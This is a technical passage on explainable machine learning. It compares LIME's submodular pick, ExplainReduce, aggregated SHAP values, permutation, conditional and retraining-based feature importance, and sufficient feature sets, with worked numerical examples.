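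c(V) = Σ_j I_j × [1 if word j appears in V, otherwise 0]

The method takes the explanation that covers the most, then the one that adds the most new coverage, and continues until it reaches the number a person is willing to read. An explanation adds nothing if all its words have already appeared. ("Submodular" is the mathematical term for diminishing returns of this kind.)

Ribeiro and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose between their two newsgroup classifiers, the original and one trained without many of the misleading words. Each person saw explanations of six posts, with six words each. People more often identified the classifier that does better on web pages when submodular pick had chosen the posts than when the posts were random. In another experiment, people marked words for deletion over three rounds of retraining. They removed 200 words on average with submodular pick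 and 157 with random posts, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate on the web pages.

People can also reach a correct general conclusion from a few image explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including one husky in snow that it misclassified as a wolf. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations of the same ten predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But this was an unusually easy case, because one rule accounted for almost everything the classifier did.

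Submodular pick would have more trouble with a word whose effect varies. Suppose "sick" counts in favour of a skateboarding video and against a restaurant. Once the chosen set includes an explanation showing one of these effects, the word counts as covered, and showing the opposite effect in another explanation adds nothing to the coverage score.

Guo and colleagues objected more broadly in 2017 that a small selection of explanations "cannot describe the full mapping learned by an ML model", and they extended the objection to SHAP in 2018. The objection is fair for submodular pick, because someone who has read explanations of six posts has no rule for predicting what the classifier will do with a seventh. There is therefore no overall fidelity to measure.

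### From hundreds of local models to five

A local explanation is a small model, so one can apply it to other cases. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) use this in *EXPLAINREDUCE* to turn a large set of local explanations into a surrogate. They had noticed that similar cases often have nearly interchangeable explanations, which makes most of the set redundant.

Suppose there are n cases and m local models g_1 to g_m, and let ℓ measure how far a local model's output is from the classifier's. The coverage of a set S of local models is the share of cases that at least one of them reproduces to within a tolerance ε:

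C(S, ε) = (number of cases j with min_{i in S} ℓ(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)) ≤ ε) / n

Finding the best set of k models is too slow in general, so ExplainReduce uses a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Add the local model that increases coverage the most.
3. Repeat until the set contains k models.

Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the best possible coverage, which is never less than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Adding all of the best k models would close the gap between the current coverage and theirs, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of it. Each greedy step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap. For five models, the guarantee is 67%, so if the best five cover 90% of cases, the greedy five cover at least 60%. The same argument applies to submodular pick.

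The guarantee is only relative to other sets of the same size from the same collection, so if all the local explanations are poor, the chosen set will be poor too. In practice, Seppäläinen and colleagues found that the greedy sets came close to the optimum. They also tried choosing models to reduce the average error, or to balance error against coverage, and the balanced version did best overall.

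They tested the method on twelve datasets, six with classifiers and six with models that predict a number. On many of these problems, five local models matched or beat a full set of 500 on test cases, and using more than five helped little. In an artificial dataset made from four clusters, each with its own linear rule, four local models came close to the four true rules.

Seppäläinen and colleagues assign a new case to one of the five models by finding the most similar training case and using the model that fits that case best. The five models and this rule give an output for every possible input, so one can measure their fidelity on new cases. This answers part of the objection about the full mapping. Guo and colleagues' own mixture of regressions has no comparable way of choosing a regression for a new case, so in this respect ExplainReduce describes more of the mapping.

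The coverage figure is less informative because, like the mixture's error in the |x| example, it uses whichever model fits each case best once the classifier's output is known. Fidelity on test cases is the fairer measure, since the nearest training case determines which model is used.

Matching 500 local explanations is also different from matching the classifier. On census income data, a single linear model was closer to the classifier on test cases than the full sets of local models were. Even so, the linear model was within the tolerance for only about 60% of cases. Local models may be a bad starting point for such a problem, however well they are combined.

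The assignment rule is also hard to interpret. It is a list of training cases, and the cases assigned to one model need not form a connected region. Seppäläinen and colleagues name this as their main limitation. A developer may therefore be unable to tell which people a given model covers, which makes errors hard to foresee, as with the mixture. The datasets Seppäläinen and colleagues used also had at most 57 features, whereas Guo and colleagues worked with images of 784 pixels.

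Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the classifier could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction itself rules out. They proved that a SHAP explanation is uninformative in this sense if the classifier could be a decision tree of any size, but informative if the tree must be shallow. Their negative results extend to any finite number of explanations, so collecting more local explanations can't replace knowing how complex the classifier is. This limit applies to conclusions drawn from the explanations alone, whereas ExplainReduce also compares its models with the classifier on new cases.

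### Averaging each feature's scores

Averaging gives the most compact result, a single number per feature. The importance I_j in submodular pick also gives one number per feature. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) tested whether it works as a ranking. I_j adds up a word's coefficients over all texts, so it favours common words. If "the" has a coefficient of 0.01 in 10,000 texts, its importance is √100 = 10. If "hockey" has a coefficient of 0.5 in 100 texts, its importance is √50, or about 7. Averaging over only the texts that contain the word reverses the order, giving 0.01 for "the" and 0.5 for "hockey".

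Van der Linden and colleagues trained one neural network to classify sentences as positive or negative and another to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They then deleted words from each text in the order of a global ranking and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. When they ranked words by LIME's importance, the probability fell only slightly more than with random deletions, and deleting the first few words made no more difference than deleting random ones. It fell much more when they ranked words by average importance per occurrence. For the 20 topics, it fell further still when they used LIME's importance but reduced it for words whose importance is spread over many topics.

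However, this test favours the average per occurrence because it compares words within one text, where all of them are present and their frequency elsewhere is irrelevant. A measure of how much a word matters across the whole dataset needs to account for its frequency.

Scientists who average local scores often use SHAP values. For each case, these add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. The SHAP value of feature i is

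φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets S of the other features. The quantity v(S) is the output one would expect from knowing only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change from revealing feature i next. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

A classifier can't run with features missing, so something has to stand in for them. Marginal replacement keeps the known values x_S and takes the others from the dataset as a whole:

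v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional replacement takes the missing values only from cases that agree with the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Marginal and conditional replacement give the same SHAP values when the features are independent but can differ otherwise (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Suppose a model outputs feature a and ignores feature b. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 in the case at hand. With marginal replacement, a gets a SHAP value of 1 and b gets 0. With conditional replacement, knowing only that b = 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8. Revealing b first adds 0.8 and revealing it second adds nothing, so b gets the average, 0.4, and a gets the remaining 0.6.

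Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 with a conditional definition but calculated it marginally, according to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for the conditional version. The same paper criticises marginal replacement because it runs the model on implausible combinations of features, where the output has little practical relevance. Rozenfeld (2024) argues in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that it is the conditional version that makes no sense causally. Marginal replacement is more common, partly because sampling from the conditional distribution is difficult.

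The usual global score is the mean absolute SHAP value, the average of |φ_i(x)| over the dataset. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists ten recent scientific papers that use it. One picks the top 20 of 48 variables for predicting physiological age, and another the top 4 of 32 for studying wastewater treatment. Most of these papers concentrate on the highest-scoring features. But a ranking also suggests that the lowest-scoring features don't matter, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether that is true.

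Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling between cases, though the average can still hide subgroups. It does not prevent cancellation within a case. Raskutti and colleagues point out, in discussing a causal version of SHAP, that a feature may raise v(S) for some sets S and lower it for others, so its SHAP value can be zero even though it contributes. They add that, to their knowledge, nobody has shown such cancellation to be common.

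### A score of zero for a feature that matters

Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that the cancellation can happen at every data point at once. In their example, the data have two features and lie on a ring in the plane. The function's output clearly varies with the first feature around the ring, but that feature's SHAP value, computed with marginal replacement, is 0 at every point.

They found the example with a linear program, a standard optimisation method. Because SHAP values are linear in the function's outputs, they could constrain these values to be zero on the ring. Under that constraint, they maximised the difference in the function's output between two points that share the second feature but not the first. They built similar examples on small grids.

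A 3×3 grid is small enough to check by hand. Let a and b each be −1, 0 or 1, and suppose only four inputs occur, in a ring around the centre and equally often. The table gives a classifier's probability for one of two classes. Inputs that never occur are in brackets.

| | a = −1 | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | (1) | 1/2 | (0) |
| b = 0 | 1/3 | (1/2) | 2/3 |
| b = −1 | (1) | 1/2 | (0) |

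On the four inputs that occur, the output is exactly 1/2 + a/6. One can predict it from a alone, and b adds nothing. Now take the case a = 1, b = 0, where the output is 2/3:

- With neither feature known, the average output is 1/2.
- With only a = 1 known, marginal replacement sets b to 0 half the time and to 1 or −1 the other half. The expected output is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/3.
- With only b = 0 known, the expected output is 1/2.
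- With both known, it is 2/3.

Revealing a before b lowers the output from 1/2 to 1/3, while revealing it after b raises the output from 1/2 to 2/3. These changes of −1/6 and +1/6 average to 0, so b gets all the credit for the output being above average. At a = −1, b = 0, the signs reverse and a again gets 0. In the other two cases, both features get 0. The mean absolute SHAP value is therefore 0 for a and 1/12 for b. Discarding a because of its score would remove the only feature needed to predict the output in this dataset.

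The cancellation depends on the corners of the grid, which marginal replacement uses even though they are off-distribution. Conditional replacement would use only the four inputs that occur, and the mean would be 1/12 for a and 0 for b. But conditional replacement can give credit to features that the model ignores, as in the example with correlation 0.8.

These examples prove that a score of zero is not a guarantee, but they don't show that ordinary training often produces such classifiers. A dishonest developer could still build one on purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that Slack and coworkers used off-distribution inputs in 2020 to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

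### Shuffling every column first

The remedy is to also compute SHAP values for the inputs that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended distribution as one where each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of all the others. The extended support is the set of inputs that can occur under this distribution. In the grid example, it contains all nine cells.

They prove that a function can be computed without feature i everywhere on the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is 0 everywhere on that support. The grid is consistent with this, because the SHAP value of a is −1/3 at the right-hand corners and 1/3 at the left-hand corners.

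The proof splits the SHAP formula into two parts, φ_i = A f − B f. A averages the values v(S) over sets that include feature i, and B averages them over sets that don't. B f doesn't depend on feature i. If φ_i is zero everywhere, A f equals B f, so A f doesn't depend on feature i either. The hard step is to show that A is invertible and that applying its inverse can't reintroduce a dependence on feature i. It follows that f doesn't depend on feature i.

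Real scores are seldom exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved an approximate version. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1, and the mean absolute SHAP value of feature i is at most ε when one both computes and averages it over the extended distribution. Then some function g that doesn't use feature i satisfies

E[(f(X) − g(X))²] ≤ d² ε

where X comes from the extended distribution.

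Shuffling each column of the data table separately gives a sample that approximates this distribution. One can then run the usual SHAP software, unchanged, on the shuffled table and average the absolute values. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way to approximate SHAP values, with an additional term for how far its results are from those it would give on a very large sample. This bound holds even if KernelSHAP's results are far from the true SHAP values.

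The approximate guarantee can be weak. A function that always outputs 1/2 has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is useful only if d² ε is below 0.25. This requires ε to be under 0.0025 with 10 features and under about 0.0001 with 48. These are worst-case figures, and the actual loss from dropping a feature may be much smaller.

The larger drawback is that shuffling makes the method rely even more on off-distribution inputs. Ordinary marginal replacement starts from a real case and fills in the missing features from real cases, but after shuffling, both the starting case and the cases used to fill it in can be artificial. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that drawing every absent feature independently worsens this problem, although the analysts in its study rated the resulting explanations the clearest of the variants they saw.

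In the grid example, shuffling raises the mean for *a* from 0 to 1/12, the same as for *b*, so nobody would discard *a*. But its whole score comes from the corners, where a higher value of *a* lowers the output, while in the real data a higher value raises it. The new score is a good reason to keep *a*, but it doesn't describe its effect in any case that occurs.

The approximate bound also applies to the average over shuffled inputs, not real ones. Half of the shuffled inputs in the grid really occur, but if one shuffled every pixel across a set of handwritten digits, almost none of the results would look like a digit. A classifier could then depend heavily on a pixel in real digits even though the average over shuffled images was small. The exact theorem avoids this problem because the extended support includes every real input.

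Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the shuffling step to people who already use SHAP averages to eliminate features. They don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for this, since better methods exist.

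## Scoring features by scrambling or removing them

SHAP values divide a classifier's output among its features without using the labels, so a feature can get a high score even if it makes the predictions worse. Another family of methods scores a feature by how much worse the predictions become without it. These methods remove the feature in different ways and can give very different scores when features are correlated.

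### Four ways to take a feature away

These methods all need a loss L(Y, f(X)), which is the penalty for predicting f(X) when the true label is Y. The loss can be 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate, or it can be the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. In the formulas below, E is the average over cases, X_j is the feature being scored, and X_rest is all the other features.

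Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, shuffles one column of the data table and runs the same classifier again:

PFI_j = E[L(Y, f(X_j′, X_rest))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

X_j′ is the shuffled value, so this is marginal replacement. The score describes this particular classifier, including its behaviour on the inputs that shuffling creates. Computing the score takes little compute because it needs only predictions.

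Conditional permutation importance, from Strobl and coworkers in 2008, has the same formula but draws the new value differently:

X_j′ ~ P(X_j | X_rest)

In conditional replacement, the new value of X_j comes from cases whose other features match those of the case being scored. This score also describes the existing classifier, but it counts only the information in X_j that the other features can't supply. Few cases match on all the other features, so in practice one has to estimate the distribution of X_j given those features. A common method, described in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025), is to predict X_j from the other features, shuffle the prediction errors among the cases, and add them back to the predictions.

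One can also delete the feature and train again. The usual name for this is leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO:

LOCO_j = E[L(Y, f_−j(X_rest))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here f_−j is a new classifier trained without X_j. The score compares the best classifiers that the chosen training procedure finds with and without the feature, which may not be the best obtainable from the data. *xplainfi* therefore separates three targets of an importance score: one fixed model, a training procedure, and the process that generated the data.

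SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2020, applies the averaging behind SHAP values to performance instead of output. It begins with the improvement that a set S of features makes possible:

v(S) = E[L(Y, f_∅)] − E[L(Y, f_S(X_S))]

f_∅ is the classifier's average prediction, and f_S is its average prediction when only the features in S are known. A feature's SAGE value is the average of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) over all orders of revealing the features, with the same weights as in the SHAP formula. The values add up to the classifier's whole improvement over its average prediction. With marginal replacement, SAGE describes this classifier. With conditional replacement and an ideal classifier, f_S is the best prediction anyone could make from S, so the scores describe the data.

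### Scores for the three-feature classifier

The classifier f = x1 · x3, where x2 is an exact copy of x1, is simple enough that we can compute all these scores by hand. It is always right before the change, so its loss of accuracy equals its error rate after the change.

Shuffling x1 replaces each value with a fresh coin toss. The new value differs from the old one half the time, and the difference changes the output only when x3 is 1, which also happens half the time. The error rate is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. The same argument gives 0.25 for x3. The classifier doesn't use x2, so x2 scores 0.

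Under conditional permutation, x2 fixes the value of x1, so the permuted x1 always equals the original and the score is 0. The feature x3 is independent of the others, so it still scores 0.25.

After retraining, the loss is 0 without x1 or x2, because either copy can replace the other, and 0.25 without x3.

For SHAP with marginal replacement, the expected output is 1/4 with nothing known, x1/2 with only x1 known, x3/2 with only x3 known, and x1 · x3 with both known. Knowing x2 never changes it, so

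φ_1 = 1/2 × [(x1/2 − 1/4) + (x1 · x3 − x3/2)]

This gives −1/8, −3/8, 1/8 and 3/8 for the cases 000, 001, 110 and 111, and the average absolute value is 0.25. By symmetry, x3 also gets 0.25.

With conditional replacement, x2 is as informative as x1, so x1 adds something only in the three of the six orders that reveal it before x2. In two of those it comes first, and in the other it follows x3:

φ_1 = 1/6 × [2(x1/2 − 1/4) + (x1 · x3 − x3/2)]

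The values are −1/12, −1/6, 1/12 and 1/6, with an average size of 0.125. The copy x2 gets the same. The feature x3 comes first in two orders and follows at least one copy in the other four:

φ_3 = 1/6 × [2(x3/2 − 1/4) + 4(x1 · x3 − x1/2)]

These values are −1/12, 1/12, −5/12 and 5/12, with an average size of 0.25.

For SAGE with squared error, always predicting the average of 1/4 gives a loss of 3/16. Knowing x1 alone or x3 alone lowers the loss by 1/16, and knowing both lowers it by the full 3/16. Averaging over the orders gives the last two rows of the table, each of which sums to 3/16 apart from rounding.

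| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation (loss of accuracy) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | How much accuracy does this classifier lose if the feature becomes noise? |
| Conditional permutation (loss of accuracy) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | How much does it lose if only the feature's unique information becomes noise? |
| Retraining (loss of accuracy) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | How much worse is the best classifier without the feature? |
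| Average absolute SHAP, marginal | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | How far does feeding in the feature move this classifier's output? |
| Average absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | How far does learning the feature's value move the output one would expect? |
| SAGE, marginal (squared error) | 0.094 | 0 | 0.094 | How much of this classifier's performance comes from feeding in the feature? |
| SAGE, conditional (squared error) | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.104 | How much of the performance can one credit to the feature's information? |

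x1 and x2 each score zero in the retraining row because deleting either one alone doesn't lower the best accuracy. Deleting both lowers it by 0.25, to the 75% achievable with x3 alone. Anyone using such scores to discard features has to remove one feature at a time and recompute the scores, or score whole groups.

*Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) introduces a score that shows which other features can replace a given feature. The method replaces the value of feature X_j with a draw from P(X_j | X_G), where G is any set of features the user chooses. An empty G gives ordinary permutation, and a G with all the other features gives conditional permutation. In the example, x1 scores 0.25 when G contains only x3 and 0 when G contains only x2, so x2, not x3, can replace x1. G can also include variables that the classifier never received, such as a protected attribute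 that a lender deleted before training.

### Extrapolation to regions without data

Shuffling x2 in the example creates off-distribution inputs, but x2 still scores 0 because the formula ignores it everywhere. A trained model has no such formula, and its output in regions without data can depend on features unrelated to the label.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested how much this matters. They generated data from a known rule with ten features, here called z1 to z10:

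y = z1 + z2 + z3 + z4 + z5 + 0 · z6 + 0.5 z7 + 0.8 z8 + 1.2 z9 + 1.5 z10 + noise

Each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise is small (standard deviation 0.1). All features are independent except z1 and z2, which have a correlation parameter of 0 or 0.9. For each setting, Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 observations, trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression, and ranked the features by permutation importance. They averaged the ranks over 50 runs, though one figure caption gives 10. The models predict a number instead of a class, but permutation importance works the same way for both.

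When all the features were independent, the three kinds of model gave the same ranking, which matched the coefficients. When the correlation was 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked z1 and z2 above z3, z4 and z5, although all five have the same coefficient. They often also ranked z1 and z2 above z9, which has a larger coefficient. The linear models kept the correct ranking.

A smaller simulation shows where the forests go wrong. The label is z1 plus a little noise, and z2 has no effect on it. z1 and z2 again have a correlation of 0.9, so the training points lie close to the diagonal of a square. Shuffling z2 scatters points over the whole square, including two corners with almost no training data.

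Each tree in a forest divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average label of the training cases in each one. The corner where z1 is high and z2 is low has no training cases, so a rectangle that covers it must extend to where there are some. If it extends towards higher z2, it includes cases with high z1, and the prediction is about right. If it extends towards lower z1, it includes cases from the other end of the diagonal, and the prediction is much too low. The forest averages both kinds of tree, so its output in the corner depends on z2 as well as z1. Shuffling z2 then changes the predictions, and the resulting importance score overstates how useful z2 is for predicting the label.

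This explains why an irrelevant feature gains importance, but not why both features in a useful pair do. Hooker and Mentch add that bunching the cases along a diagonal strengthens the signal that z1 and z2 share, so the trees split on one or the other more often. The effect can also reverse. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports that tree-based methods understate the importance of correlated features when their coefficients and their correlation have opposite signs.

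Neural networks have a different problem. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data from the smaller simulation, and their predictions differed much more away from the diagonal than near it. These arbitrary fluctuations add to the importance scores that shuffling produces.

A linear regression has neither problem. Its expected permutation importance is

2 β_j² Σ_i (x_ij − x̄_j)²

where β_j is the fitted coefficient and x̄_j is the feature's average. The correlation with other features doesn't appear in this formula. But a linear model extrapolates well in the simulation only because the true rule is linear, and real data offer no such guarantee.

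Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show how badly a regression can extrapolate. They fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features to a well-known Boston house-price dataset. It explained about 92% of the variance in test data. Shuffling the feature for land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so always guessing the average price would have done far better. The regression also extrapolated badly in the SHAP calculation. The average price is 22.5, but one house with a predicted price of 6.0 had a SHAP value of 448 for its tax rate, and one of the predictions used to calculate that value was about −1,000.

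A classifier that outputs probabilities can't produce numbers like these, but it can assign a high probability to the wrong class when the input is impossible. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

As a remedy, Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffle. They convert each feature to a bell-shaped scale, predict it from the others, shuffle the prediction errors and convert the result back, which keeps every value within the range of the data. They proved that the new points have the same distribution as the originals if the converted features behave like correlated normal variables. With this shuffle, the zoning feature's score fell from about 220 to 0.72. Another of their methods, which generates artificial copies of the features called knockoffs, lowered it only to 54.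 Both methods were designed to avoid the same problem, so such a large gap suggests that at least one of them represented the dependence between the features poorly.

They also repeated Hooker and Mentch's simulation with a correlation of 0.9. The random forest again exaggerated the importance of the correlated pair, but the neural network, which explained 99% of the variance in new data, hardly did. On the house prices, shuffling affected the forest least. One can't tell from the type of model alone whether permutation scores will be reliable. A simple check, which Borgonovo and colleagues used, is to plot the predictions on shuffled data next to the ordinary predictions and look for values far outside the usual range.

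### The dispute over what to be true to

The right score for z1 in Hooker and Mentch's simulation depends on the standard used. Hooker and Mentch compared the permutation scores with the coefficients, by which z1 should score the same as z3. Borgonovo and colleagues instead calculated the scores conditional permutation would give if applied to the true rule. By this standard, z1 scores 0.167 when the features are independent but only 0.033 when its correlation with z2 is 0.9, which is less than the 0.044 for z7, whose coefficient is half as large. A linear regression with ordinary shuffling gives the right answer by the coefficients but the wrong one by the conditional standard.

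Chen and colleagues described this choice as being true to the model or true to the data, and the rows of the table for x1, x2 and x3 show both options. Ordinary permutation and the marginal versions of SHAP and SAGE give x1 a high score and its copy zero, because the classifier reads only x1. Retraining gives both copies zero, because a retrained classifier can use either one in place of the other. The conditional versions of SHAP and SAGE split the credit between them, because both carry the same information.

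Being true to the data can matter for practical decisions as well as for science. A hospital deciding which tests to keep paying for can drop x1 and retrain without losing performance, despite x1's permutation score of 0.25. Hooker and Mentch found a similar discrepancy in records of hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high under a forest's standard permutation score, but quite low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest before measuring the loss. They warn that someone screening features with the standard score might have kept temperature and thrown out the year, harming later analysis. Permutation scores also rely on implausible inputs, which is the objection *shapr* raises to marginal SHAP values.

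Those who want to be true to the model reply that a score should describe the function someone is actually going to use. If the field that stores x1 breaks, it is no help that a different classifier could have managed with x2. Conditional SHAP also gives credit to features the model ignores, such as x2. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, work out how large this misplaced credit can be. If a linear model uses feature a and ignores feature b, and their correlation is ρ, the average squared conditional SHAP values are proportional to

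a: 1 − 3ρ²/4
b: ρ²/4

At ρ = 0.9, the only feature the model uses scores about 0.39, and the unused feature scores about 0.20. Rozenfeld, who takes the same side, traces the disagreement to the unstated assumptions each version of SHAP makes to fill in missing causal information.

Off-distribution inputs can even be useful for understanding a model. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model with products of features on 7,000 simulated cases. Two of the features, a and b, were nearly identical and had no connection with the label. The fitted model still contained the term 0.36a − 0.36b, which is almost exactly zero on unshuffled data. The model explained 99.7% of the variance in test cases, so the term could not be detected from its accuracy. Shuffling a or b stops the two parts from cancelling, so both features get a positive permutation score. These scores wrongly suggest that a and b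 are connected with the label, but they correctly show that the model uses both, which is useful to anyone who expects the two inputs to diverge later, as two sensors might. König and colleagues argue more generally that replacing a feature with less regard to the others forces the model to extrapolate but gives more insight into its mechanism, which they consider highly desirable for purposes such as safety.

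Permutation scores are better suited than conditional scores to drawing conclusions about a trained classifier, but they mix its behavior on real inputs with its behavior on impossible ones. Computing the conditional score as well helps separate the two. If both scores are high, the classifier depends on information that only this feature supplies. If only the permutation score is high, either the classifier uses a feature that others could replace, or the drop in performance comes mainly from inputs that never occur.

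The conflict also shrinks if the model relies evenly on correlated features. Chen and colleagues' gene simulation used a lasso, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group. With an elastic net, scores that are true to the model also spread credit over the whole group.

### Which measures estimate the same thing

Some of the apparent disagreement disappears when one works out what each score would be for an ideal model with unlimited data. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) do this for a dozen methods in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*. They require only that a score be zero exactly when the feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features supply.

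Let m(X) be the best possible prediction from all the features under squared error, and m_rest(X_rest) the best one without feature j. Then

E[(m(X) − m_rest(X_rest))²] = retraining score = 1/2 × conditional permutation score

The factor of one half comes from what each method substitutes for m(X). Among cases that agree on all the other features, m(X) varies around its mean, m_rest. Retraining replaces m(X) with m_rest, while conditional permutation replaces it with another random draw. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw.

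In the three-feature example, the best prediction without x3 is x1/2, which has a squared error of 0.125. Conditionally permuting x3 instead gives 0.25. With accuracy in place of squared error, removal and conditional permutation both give x3 a score of 0.25. The relationship between the two scores therefore depends on the loss, as *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) also notes.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues conclude that treating retraining and conditional permutation as different kinds of importance just because only one trains a new model is misleading. This is right for someone studying the data, but the difference still matters to someone studying a particular flawed classifier. Conditional permutation measures how much performance that classifier loses when the feature is scrambled, while retraining tests a new model without the feature.

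Reyero Lobo and colleagues also dispute Ewald and colleagues' claim that permutation importance can't tell us whether a feature adds anything to the others. They argue that an ideal model ignores features that add nothing, so shuffling them has no effect. In their simulations with ten correlated features and 5,000 cases, permutation importance gave a useless feature a score of about zero, while conditional SAGE and scores based on one feature alone did not.

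To see what this result covers, suppose that x2 in the three-feature example differs from x1 in 1% of cases, while the label is still x1 · x3 and the classifier is unchanged.

| Loss of accuracy | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Retraining | 0.005 | 0 | 0.25 |

All three methods now give x2 a score of zero and x1 a score above zero. But the permutation score for x1 is 50 times the retraining score, so methods that agree on which features score zero can still differ widely on the size of the other scores. If x1 has an exact copy, the methods disagree even on the zeros, because x1 scores 0.25 under permutation and 0 under the other two. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others.

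The result also depends on the model being close to ideal. Ewald and colleagues' linear model was extremely accurate, yet it gave permutation importance to two features unrelated to the label. Reyero Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that meeting their requirement in theory guarantees nothing for a finite sample, and they know of no fully valid statistical test for permutation importance. When features are highly correlated, a positive permutation score is weak evidence that a feature is related to the label.

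Retraining has its own source of error, since the new model may be worse than the best one available without the feature. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that the error in a retraining score depends on this shortfall, and that for SAGE such errors add up over all subsets of features. Conditional permutation is safer in that, according to Reyero Lobo and colleagues, it reliably identifies useless features if either the predictive model or the model of how the features depend on each other is correct.

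### Small steps instead of shuffling

Ordinary shuffling makes the model extrapolate, and conditional methods shrink the scores of correlated features. In a linear model where feature a has coefficient β and correlation ρ with another feature, the conditional score is proportional to β²(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.99, only about 2% of β² is left, so an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.15 would outrank a correlated feature with a coefficient of 1. Hooker and Mentch accept this shrinkage as expected of a score of unique information. Zhu and Apley consider it as serious a fault as extrapolation and propose a method meant to avoid both.

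It builds on accumulated local effects, a way of plotting how a model responds to one feature:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain about equally many cases.
2. For each case, find the interval its own value falls in. Compute the model's output at the top of that interval minus its output at the bottom, leaving the other features as they are.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
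4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, which gives a curve.

Every input in this calculation is close to a real case, so the model hardly has to extrapolate. The variance of the curve can serve as an importance score, but step 3 loses information. If a feature raises the output for half the cases in an interval and lowers it equally for the other half, the average is zero. Zhu and Apley therefore keep the individual differences, link them into many paths through the data, and take the variance over all the resulting curves together. When a feature's effect simply adds to the others' effects, the score is the variance of that effect, even if the features are strongly correlated.

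In their tests, when the model extrapolated well, this score ranked features similarly to ordinary permutation and marginal SHAP, using a fraction of the computation. When the model extrapolated badly, the new score's ranking was closer to the true one.

Borgonovo and colleagues built two simpler scores from the same local differences and tested them on Hooker and Mentch's simulation. One gave a ranking far from the one they had calculated as the truth, and its values depend on the choice of intervals. The other gave z1 and z2 the same importance as z3, z4 and z5. They say this ignores the correlation, but the coefficients imply equal importance, so someone who wants to know how the model responds to each feature would call it correct.

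The approach works best for features that can change by a small amount, unlike yes/no features. In the three-feature example, finding the local effect of x1 means comparing the outputs at x1 = 0 and x1 = 1 with x2 held fixed, and one of those two inputs never occurs.

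## Sets of features that fix the classifier's output

Most of the scores so far are averages, so they may not hold for individual inputs. Some conclusions about a classifier are proved to hold for every input in a stated range. These conclusions are about which features fix the output and which can change it.

Bassan and colleagues defined the main kinds of these sets in 2024 for classifiers with two classes and yes/no features. Let f(x_S; z_rest) be the output when the features in S keep their values from case x and the others take theirs from some input z.

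- A set S is *sufficient* for x if f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every z. It is globally sufficient if this holds for every x as well.
- A set is *contrastive* for x if changing only its features can change the output. It is globally contrastive if this is true of every x.
- A feature is *necessary* for x if every sufficient set for x contains it. This is equivalent to saying that changing the feature alone changes the output. A globally necessary feature is necessary for every x.
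- A feature is *redundant* for x if one can drop it from any sufficient set for x and still have a sufficient set. A globally redundant feature is redundant for every x.

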